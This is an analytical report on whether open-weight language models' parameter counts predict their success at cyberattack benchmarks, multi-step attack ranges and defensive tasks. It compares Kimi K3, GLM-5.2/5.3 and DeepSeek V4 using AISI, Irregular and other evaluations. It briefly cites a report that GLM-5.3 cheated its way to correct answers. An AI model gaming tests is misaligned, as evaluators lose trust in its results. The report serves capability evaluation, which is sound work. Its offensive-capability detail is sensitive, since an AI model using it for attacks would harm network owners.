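Training compute takes into account how much text a model learned from, which neither parameter count does. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) estimates it as three times the computation needed to run the model over the training text. Running the model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the resulting errors takes about twice as much again. The total is

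training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Compute may predict ability better than either count because the loss depends on both size and data. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to dense models,

loss = *E* + *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ*,

where *N* is the parameter count, *D* the number of training tokens, *E* the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters fitted constants. More parameters reduce only the second term. Two 32-billion-parameter models trained on 5 and 30 trillion tokens look identical by size, but the second has six times the training compute and should predict text better.

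However, the compute formula leaves out idle experts. Two models with the same number of active parameters and the same amount of training text get the same compute figure, even if one has 30 times as many total parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) therefore treats total parameters, active parameters and training tokens as three separate inputs. The compute figure also doesn't reflect the quality of the text or the purpose of post-training. Normann and colleagues more than doubled their small model's success rate at privilege escalation with very little extra compute.

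### Extending the Qwen3 line to larger models

The CTF-Dojo table includes three large mixture-of-experts models, so it is possible to see which count fits better. Qwen3-32B scored 22.0%, and the dense series gained 4.35 points per doubling. Extending that line gives

predicted score = 22.0 + 4.35 × log₂(*N*/32),

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. The table below uses three versions of *N*: the total count, the active count and their geometric mean, √(total × active). Practitioners sometimes use the geometric mean as a rule of thumb for the size of an equally capable dense model. Zhuo and colleagues list the third model only as Qwen3-Coder, and the calculation assumes the 480-billion-parameter version.

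| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Predicted from total | Predicted from active | Predicted from geometric mean | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 / 32 | 44% | 22% | 33% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 | 41% | 23% | 32% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 / 35 | 39% | 23% | 31% | 24.5% |

The total count overpredicts every score, by about 15 points on average. The active count underpredicts by about 4, and the geometric mean overpredicts by about 5. The clearest comparison is between Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B, which have the same active count, although Kimi K2 has 31 times the total. Kimi K2 solved 81 of the 323 tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 71. If the ten extra tasks came entirely from the larger total, each doubling of the total would have added only 0.6 points. In the Palisade test by Air and colleagues, the active count also matched completion rates better than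 the total did.

But the result depends on the slope. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 gained only 1.6 points per doubling. With that flatter slope, the total count predicts 30%, 29% and 28%. Its average error is about 3 points, compared with 4.5 points for the active count.

A different set of tasks changes the result too. On the 658 training challenges, without published solutions, the two dense Qwen3 models gained 3.6 points per doubling. Extending that line to the two mixture-of-experts models that Zhuo and colleagues also tested gives:

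| Model | Predicted from total | Predicted from active | Predicted from geometric mean | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 31% | 18% | 24% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 18% | 25% | 30.4% |

Here the active count is the worst predictor, giving scores 6 points too low for Qwen3-Coder and 12 points too low for DeepSeek-V3. The geometric mean predicts Qwen3-Coder's score almost exactly, and the total count comes closest for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 may have had an advantage, since Zhuo and colleagues used it to write the software set-ups for these challenges.

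Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line cannot hold indefinitely. For InterCode-CTF alone, the same method with the total count predicts that Kimi K2 will solve 126% of the tasks. The three large models also come from three developers with different training methods, so even a perfect fit would not show that either count caused the scores. The example still rules out extending the average dense slope by total parameters, because that prediction is too high in all five cases.

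### Dense-equivalent size

A mixture-of-experts model's dense-equivalent size is the size of the dense model that would perform equally well after the same training. A natural place to look for it is between the model's active and total parameter counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says a mixture-of-experts model costs more to run than a dense model with the same active count, but less than one with the same total count. Running cost is different from ability, though, and a search found no published derivation of the geometric-mean rule.

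The closest support comes from Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text. The total count accounted for 92.6% of the variation in loss and the active count for 64.1%, while a formula using both reached 98.8%. Their preferred law is approximately

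loss ∝ total^(−0.052) × sparsity^(0.018),

where sparsity is the number of experts divided by the number used per token. (The full law has another, very small term for the number of experts.) If sparsity is roughly the total count divided by the active count, this becomes

loss ∝ total^(−0.034) × active^(−0.018).

The total count then has almost twice the weight of the active count, whereas the geometric mean weights them equally. These weights give DeepSeek-V3 a dense-equivalent size of about 250 billion parameters, compared with 158 billion from the geometric mean. Both figures are speculative for a model over 200 times as large as any in the study. Nakamura and colleagues' mathematics results also suggest that a size matched on loss may be too high for reasoning tasks.

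The right conversion also depends on the amount of training text. According to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), the advantage of a mixture-of-experts design grows with more training tokens and shrinks as the active count rises. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports an extreme case, using tiny models with 10 million active parameters. After training on 200 million tokens, the mixture-of-experts versions did worse than dense models with the same active count, so their dense-equivalent size was below even their active count. After 4 billion tokens, they did better.

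Comparisons with older models are no more reliable. The geometric mean gives Mixtral-8x7B a dense-equivalent size of about 25 billion parameters, but *Mixtures of Experts and scaling laws*, from the cloud company Nebius, notes that it competed with 70-billion-parameter models when it came out. Mixtral has only 47 billion parameters in total, so better training probably explains part of its performance.

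Using the total count can also make performance appear to decline as models get larger. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) claims that security performance peaks at an intermediate size. It argues that larger models are so good at filling in what normal input should look like that they miss the anomalies that reveal an attack. Its main evidence is a chart that plots twelve models' scores at assessing code, network traffic, logs and agent records against total parameters. If the largest models are sparse, their low active counts could explain a decline at that end of the chart. Assessing records is also a different skill from carrying out an attack.

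### Capability per parameter over time

As training improves, models can do more with the same number of total or active parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes this as a rise in capability density, a model's ability per parameter, measured relative to other models. Li puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and Tan and colleagues put it at 3.3. At Li's rate, a new model could match one ten times its size from about a year earlier.

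If this applied to CTF tasks, the Qwen3 slope would imply a gain of about 15 points a year at a fixed size. The CTF-Dojo scores don't show a steady gain. Qwen3 beat the older Qwen2.5-Coder by about 5 points at 14 billion parameters but trailed it by about 1 point at 32 billion, though Qwen2.5-Coder's focus on programming may have helped it.

Li argues that density rises for reasoning but not for factual knowledge, because a model can learn a more efficient way to reason but has to store each unrelated fact separately. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, scores on Li's factual questions rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero and below the 1.3 points that the density law predicts. A new small model might therefore match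 an older, larger one at planning an attack but still know fewer of the details it needs. A harness that supplies those details, as TermiAgent's exploit library does, would reduce that disadvantage.

Factual recall also roughly indicates the size of closed models. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5 on the XBOW web tasks in the same harness, but Li found that it recalled fewer facts, so more parameters probably don't explain its gain. GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than either, and Li estimates its size at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Its further improvement may be partly due to size. These inferences are weak because models that decline to answer when they are unsure score lower than their knowledge warrants.

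Among open-weight models, the newest is often the largest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models develop exploits for flaws in a browser component. The previous best open-weight model scored 24%. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra parameters from the effect of newer training.

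### Numerical precision

Rounding a model's parameters leaves the count unchanged but can alter the model's behaviour. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. To reduce precision, software typically divides the parameters into small groups, gives each group a scale and rounds every parameter to the nearest available value. The rounding errors slightly change the output of each layer and occasionally change which token the model chooses next.

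Memory use falls in proportion to the number of bits used to store each parameter. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits and 336 gigabytes at 4 bits. Hivenet, a cloud-computing company, warns against calculating memory use from the active parameter count, which would wrongly suggest that a 4-bit copy fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

A user with limited memory has to choose between higher precision and more parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits both need 16 gigabytes for their parameters. Rounding would have to lower Qwen3-32B's CTF-Dojo score by almost 9 points to cancel its lead over Qwen3-8B. But a loss that hardly shows on short tasks could matter over a long attack. If rounding lowered success per step from 97% to 96%, the chance of completing 32 independent steps would fall from 38% to 27%.

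Extreme rounding must eventually destroy knowledge as well, since a parameter stored in 2 bits can't hold more than 2 bits of information. A fair comparison of model sizes therefore needs every model at the same precision. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a study outside cybersecurity, used the same method to round five models with 494 million to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model could not finish its reasoning in the space available, partly because the graphics card lacked the memory for a longer attempt.

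## Short tasks and long attack chains

Most of the measured advantage of larger models comes from short tasks. Models that tie on single tasks do separate on long attack chains, but the larger model is often not ahead. This counts against the possibility that size matters more in long attacks, where small differences in reliability compound over dependent steps.

### AISI's 70 tasks and 32-step network

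The most direct comparison comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on both short tasks and a cyber range, then looked for closed models with similar results.

The short part has 70 tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

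To test long attack chains, AISI used "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack passes through four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from 14 in its earlier paper. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the 70 tasks | Lag | Result on "The Last Ones" | Lag |
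|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Both models did worse on the range than their short-task scores suggested. AISI's headline figure for the lag behind closed models is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But V4-Pro's result on the range implies a longer lag, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was already behind the best closed models at the time.

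The tie between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks appears robust. It held at all four levels of difficulty, so easy tasks alone can't explain it. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. In its own tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

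AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, though its other ranges gave broadly similar results. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably lowers their scores slightly.

### Why a model stalls

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that such a curve doesn't show whether the model lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or has the skill but fails to keep a long plan going.

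The later steps also need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A model that completes the first third of the steps has therefore done less than a third of the work.

An attacker with a cheap model can run it many times, which helps if the model fails at random but not if it reaches a step that it can never pass. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs.

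One way to find out would be to give the model the step where it stalled as a separate task. AISI doesn't report such a test, but results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, suggest a problem with long plans. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (Irregular, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved three difficult Atomic Tasks, which each have a single objective, but none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit, then failed to use that progress to complete the rest of the attack. Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was sustained execution, since its individual techniques were about as sophisticated as those of leading closed models.

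Closed models can have this weakness too. GPT-5.3-Codex tied with GLM-5.2 on AISI's short tasks, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it also completed no scenario, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run. Opus 4.6 tied with both on the short tasks, but Irregular found it stronger than GLM-5.2 at carrying attacks through to the end, so similar short-task scores did not mean similar performance on long attacks.

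### More results that change with length

In November 2026, the testing company Vals ran several models on two simulated company networks. The model had to break into one through a public website, and in the other it had to compromise one company to reach a second company's network. Mediafax, summarising a report in WIRED, says a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. On the harder, two-company network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21.

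The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the two percentages as averages over the two tests. If each network counts equally, DeepSeek scored about 78% on the easier network, compared with about 75% for the OpenAI model, and was 19 points behind on the harder one. This calculation is rough, and it implies that the OpenAI model did better on the harder network than on the easier one, so the counts out of 31 may come from particular runs.

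Neither account specifies which DeepSeek model Vals used, which seriously limits what the result can show about size. DeepSeek sells a large Pro model and a much smaller Flash model. Vals AI (2026) ranked V4.1 Flash first among open-weight models on its general index in September, so Flash is a plausible candidate. If Vals used it, a fairly small model came within 8 points of one of OpenAI's best. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

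A ranking of models can reverse between short and long tasks. The security company A Security gave models 100 leads to investigate in practice web applications with planted weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, found 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than either. On CyScenarioBench, however, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A Security's harness divided the work among four agents and specified where to look, which removes much of the planning that a long attack requires.

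GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of single exploits. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. But the leading closed models were far ahead on Irregular's long scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra scored 9 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the closed models' tests were not identical to GLM-5.3's.

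Memorization may be one reason short-task scores overstate what a model can do in a long attack. When Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source software, code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A purpose-built network contains less that a model could have memorized.

Success on one long attack doesn't guarantee success on a harder one either. AISI later built Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time despite solving seven other scenarios. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI doesn't publish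 these models' sizes, so the role of size is unknown.

### A larger model and a better-trained one

The open-weight models released after GLM-5.2 allow a more informative comparison, because one is much larger than GLM-5.2 and another is the same size but had more training.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the larger model, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a CyScenarioBench scenario. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one. Irregular found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack, reading tool output correctly and recovering from failed approaches.

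Kimi K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones". In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

The average of 17 steps includes that one success, so the other nine runs averaged about 15. Since the model passed every step at least once, its usual failures look more like a lack of reliability than a missing skill. If all steps were equally hard and independent, averages of 11 and 17 would correspond to success rates of about 92% and 96% per step, so the two models may differ only slightly at each step.

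Missing skill still limits Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the browser test. Its stages range from triggering the faulty code to making the browser run code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 reached the last stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average. Each task concerns a single flaw, so poor planning across a network can't be the cause.

According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training. In Irregular's tests, it solved three of 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 has just over a quarter of Kimi K3's total parameters.

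The model card also compares the three models on shorter tests, including CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, a collection of 869 exploitation tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 36 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 70 of 869 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% |

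Better training can improve a model's results more on deeper tasks, even with no increase in size. GLM-5.3 is no larger than GLM-5.2, but its odds of success were 1.6 times as high on CyberGym and 3.7 times as high on ExploitGym with the longer limit. Kimi K3, which is larger, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with odds 1.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on CyberGym and 1.9 times on ExploitGym. Kimi K3's results therefore aren't enough to show that size helps more as the work gets deeper.

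The time limits put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage because it is slower. Z.ai adjusted the limits to assume 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, Kimi K3 writes about 860,000 tokens in six hours and GLM-5.3 writes about 830,000 in two. Comparing Kimi K3's six-hour runs with GLM-5.3's two-hour runs is therefore fairer, and GLM-5.3 still leads by 105 tasks to 70.

Z.ai tested its own model and didn't mention GLM-5.2 in its notes on the ExploitGym set-up. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. Irregular's independent result makes it harder to attribute the gains to Z.ai's own testing, since GLM-5.2 had solved no scenarios.

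### Parameter counts beside long-chain results

The table below lists the four models by total parameters. Z.ai's model card gives 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.2 shares its base. The active count for both is Z.ai's published figure for the original GLM-5, on the assumption that later versions kept it. The counts for V4-Pro are DeepSeek's approximate figures.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | "The Last Ones" | CyScenarioBench |
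|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | Step 17 on average, 1 of 10 runs completed | At least 1 scenario |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 1,600 | about 49 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | about 40 | Not reported | 3 of 13 scenarios |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | about 40 | Step 11 on average | 0 scenarios |

The models' order by parameter count only partly matches their order by performance. Kimi K3 has the most total and active parameters, and it got further on the range than GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did worse there than GLM-5.2, despite having about twice as many total parameters and slightly more active ones. On CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3 solved more scenarios than Kimi K3 appears to have solved, and two models of equal size scored three and zero.

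V4-Pro's poor result is probably not specific to AISI's network. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, the independent researcher Lebovic (2026) tested the model on ten penetration-testing scenarios with budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens. It did worse overall than GLM-5.1, an earlier model from Z.ai, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could do more than either alone.

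Even the comparison between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which favours size, leaves most of the gap to the closed models unexplained. Kimi K3 gained six steps over GLM-5.2 with 1.9 more doublings of total parameters, or about 3.2 steps per doubling. At that rate, a model would need about 35 trillion parameters to average 28.5 steps. That is more than twice the upper end of Li's estimated range for GPT-5.5, one of the strongest US models of that spring. Two models are a weak basis for extrapolation, and some of the six steps probably came from better training. If so, size alone adds fewer steps per doubling, and the required model would be even larger.

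### Running out of context

A model can also fail on a long attack simply because the record of the attack no longer fits into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on attacks of increasing complexity. It included 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine, seven that could also include harmless machines, and five chains in which the agent had to use one compromised machine to reach the next. Three more tasks had a web firewall, which no model got past. Each model had five attempts per task.

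Qwen3-32B solved two of the 17 single-machine tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved one and DeepSeek-R1 solved none. All three scored zero on everything else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven of the single-machine tasks and scored 27% on the chains. Liu and colleagues report that the open-weight models often exceeded their context limits and stopped, even though the harness used a separate model to summarise the record.

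If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, a window of 128,000 tokens would be full after 64 steps, well before the 150 steps that the longer PACEbench tasks allowed. A window of one million tokens would last for 500 steps. If the model rereads the whole record at every step and the token budget counts all of that text, a budget of 100 million tokens would run out after about 316 steps, before the larger window is full.

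PACEbench is only modest evidence that context length caused the failures on the chains. A model that solves one or two of 17 single-machine tasks would be unlikely to complete a chain of them, however long its context window. PACEbench also lists limited ability and safety refusals as possible causes. The three models don't rank by size, since Qwen3-32B finished ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but by only one task.

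Context length depends on training and design, so it can change while the parameter count stays the same. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a separate training stage that extended the model's context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens, mainly with long records of agents at work. SemiAnalysis reports a context window of one million tokens for GLM-5.2, and Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports the same for V4-Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists a one-million-token window for Beam, a smaller model with 501 billion total and 23 billion active parameters.

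Short context windows are therefore no longer an obvious explanation for failure. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both had windows of one million tokens, yet neither completed AISI's range, and they stopped at different points. They may still have used the information in their context badly, as the models did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test.

### Whether size matters more as chains lengthen

Some evidence supports the claim. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is small on CyberGym and much clearer on the range. In the Palisade test by Air and colleagues, models with more active parameters completed the whole task more often, but they did not gain root, an earlier step, more often. Hortea and colleagues also found that the largest of their very small models lasted longest in a series of requests.

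The evidence against it is at least as strong. In AISI's study, V4-Pro is larger than GLM-5.2 by both counts, yet it fell further behind the closed models when the task became longer. The models in the CTF-Dojo size series were trained much more alike, and there larger size improved the odds of success no more on the harder collections than on the easy one. However, none of those tasks is as long as a cyber range. GLM-5.3 shows that a model can improve greatly on long attacks without added parameters.

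A better explanation for these results is that long chains magnify any advantage in reliability. That advantage can come from more parameters, reinforcement learning on long tasks, or a harness that keeps better records. Adding parameters may therefore make a bigger absolute difference on a long attack than on a short task, but so will better training, so parameter count doesn't necessarily explain a larger share of the differences between models on long attacks.

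Short-task scores are more useful than parameter counts for forecasting performance on long attack chains, despite their flaws. GLM-5.2 beat V4-Pro on both AISI's 70 short tasks and the range, although V4-Pro is larger by both parameter counts. CyberGym ranks GLM-5.3 first, Kimi K3 second and GLM-5.2 third, the same order as their reported results on CyScenarioBench. However, the short tasks did not predict how far each model would get. GLM-5.2 tied with Opus 4.6 on them but then stalled at step 11 of 32.

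## Whether size predicts defensive ability

Larger open-weight models are better at recognising phishing messages and malicious websites, but there is little evidence that size helps with harder defensive work. One test of finding flaws in code compares two sizes of the same open-weight family, and the larger model scored barely above chance. A search found no such comparison for open-ended hunting through logs or for containing an attacker on a live network.

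There are reasons to expect size to matter. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) points out that each stage of threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network, depends on the one before. For example, an analyst can't reliably remove an intruder without first tracing the intruder's path. More reliable steps should therefore help defenders as much as attackers. Tan and colleagues, however, argue that the largest models are worse at security work because they overlook the anomalies that reveal an attack.

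### Phishing and other short tasks

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) ran eight tests on a set of models that includes Llama at four sizes, though the models are now old. In two of the tests, the model attacks a simulated computer network and tries to take it over. The other six cover malicious messages, phishing websites, questions about known threats, flaws in code (two tests) and code repair.

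Most tests use macro-F1 as the score. F1 for a class, such as "malicious", is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's positive answers that are right and *R* is the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across classes. The attack score is the share of machines taken over, and the repair score measures similarity to the official fix. Each score is out of 100 and is the average of five runs.

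| Test | Naive baseline | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks (two tests) | 20.8 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 20.1 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Malicious messages | 52.4 | 42.0 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Phishing websites | 50.4 | 30.0 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Threat questions | 25.0 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
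| Flaws in code (two tests) | 48.9 | 46.2 | 46.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Code repair | 83.2 | 66.7 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Average of all eight tests | 43.8 | 38.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 71.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size has a substantial effect, but in Llama 3.1 the effect is mostly on the two attack tests. Those tests account for about 10 of the 14 points by which the 70-billion-parameter version leads the 8-billion one overall. On the other six tests, the average rose only from 66.3 to 71.3, or 1.6 points per doubling of parameter count, compared with 13 on the attack tests.

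This comparison is a little unfair to the defensive tests because some scores were already near the maximum. On malicious messages, the 8-billion-parameter model was 12 points short of a perfect score and the 70-billion-parameter model was 3.2 points short. The score rose most between 1 and 3 billion parameters, where it roughly doubled. For this task, a model mainly needs to be above a minimum size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest model did especially badly on websites because the pages are long.

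Of the two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.3, the later release, scored 71.8 and the other scored 68.7. Parameter count can't explain this difference. More than half of it comes from finding flaws in code, and nearly all the rest comes from the attack tests.

Phi-3.5-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 71.0 on the threat questions, slightly above both of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Size also mattered less in a smaller follow-up test that gave models the web page behind each question. Llama 3.2 3B gained 27 points, more than twice the gap by which it had originally trailed Llama 3.1 70B. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse, apparently because it could not process the extra text well.

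### Finding flaws in code

On the two code tests, Llama 3.1 scored 49.1 at 8 billion parameters and 51.0 at 70 billion, while guessing scored 48.9. Llama 3.3, also at 70 billion, scored 57.7. The newer release raised the score by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 points from the nearly ninefold increase in parameters.

The tests are a weak measure of the skill, though. Each uses 500 functions taken out of their programs, without the code that calls them. The two tests also seem to draw on the same collection, since both sources contain 27,318 functions. Nearly every model scores close to chance, so the tests could miss a real effect of size.

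Repair scores rise with model size, but they are a poor measure of repair ability. No model beat a baseline that returned the flawed code unchanged. A typical fix changes only a few lines, so code that still contains the flaw closely resembles the official repair and can score well. A valid comparison would require running each repaired program to check that the flaw is gone and everything else still works.

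A more realistic test comes from Hacktron, a company that sells automated security reviews. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the company's harness on Fider, an open-source web application for collecting user feedback. The models had to find 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had already fixed. The fixes became public after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access.

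| Model | Open-weight | Flaws found (of 15) | Critical or high-severity flaws found (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Yes | 3 | 2 |

The results don't establish a ranking by size. Pedhapati and colleagues give no parameter counts and don't say whether they used the Pro or the much smaller Flash version of DeepSeek V4. Kimi K2.7 found one flaw fewer than GLM-5.2, which is the smaller model if Kimi K2.7 kept the trillion parameters of Kimi K2. But the test covered 15 flaws in one application, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Scores on AISLE's flaw-recognition tests also didn't follow parameter count.

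The harness made as much difference as the choice between some of these models. GPT-5.5 found 11 flaws when run in Hacktron's harness and 7 when run in OpenAI's Codex. That difference of four equals the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in Hacktron's harness. Hacktron has a commercial interest in this result. It also took its list of flaws from reports by two other vendors of AI security tools, so the test leaves out any flaws that those tools missed.

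An attacker could use the same skill, so these results measure defence only in the sense that a defender might find the flaw first.

### Hunting for intruders in logs

A defender searching logs has much less information to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no hint about where to look. The records included traces of real attack techniques, which the researchers had shifted in time and disguised with new names. Each model had to query the database and report the exact time of each malicious event.

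The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every tactic (a stage of an attack, such as gaining entry or stealing passwords). Opus 4.6 did so for 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 did so for none.

The model found half the events for five tactics but under 4% overall, possibly because most malicious events belong to tactics it handled badly. The overall figure may therefore understate how often the model would notice that something was wrong, which is sometimes all a defender needs before calling in a person.

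In a later run with 11 models, the best result was still only 4.49%, again from Opus 4.6, at $17.98 per run. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07 and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. Some models stopped before using all 50 of their queries, wrongly treating the task as finished.

Kumar, who runs the security automation company Simbian, said in MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* that defence is harder than attack because an attacker has a clear target, whereas a defender has only partial traces. Simbian sells the remedy it proposes, a harness that keeps the model investigating. Still, it is reasonable to argue that an attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit worked, while a defender who finds nothing can't tell whether there is nothing to find.

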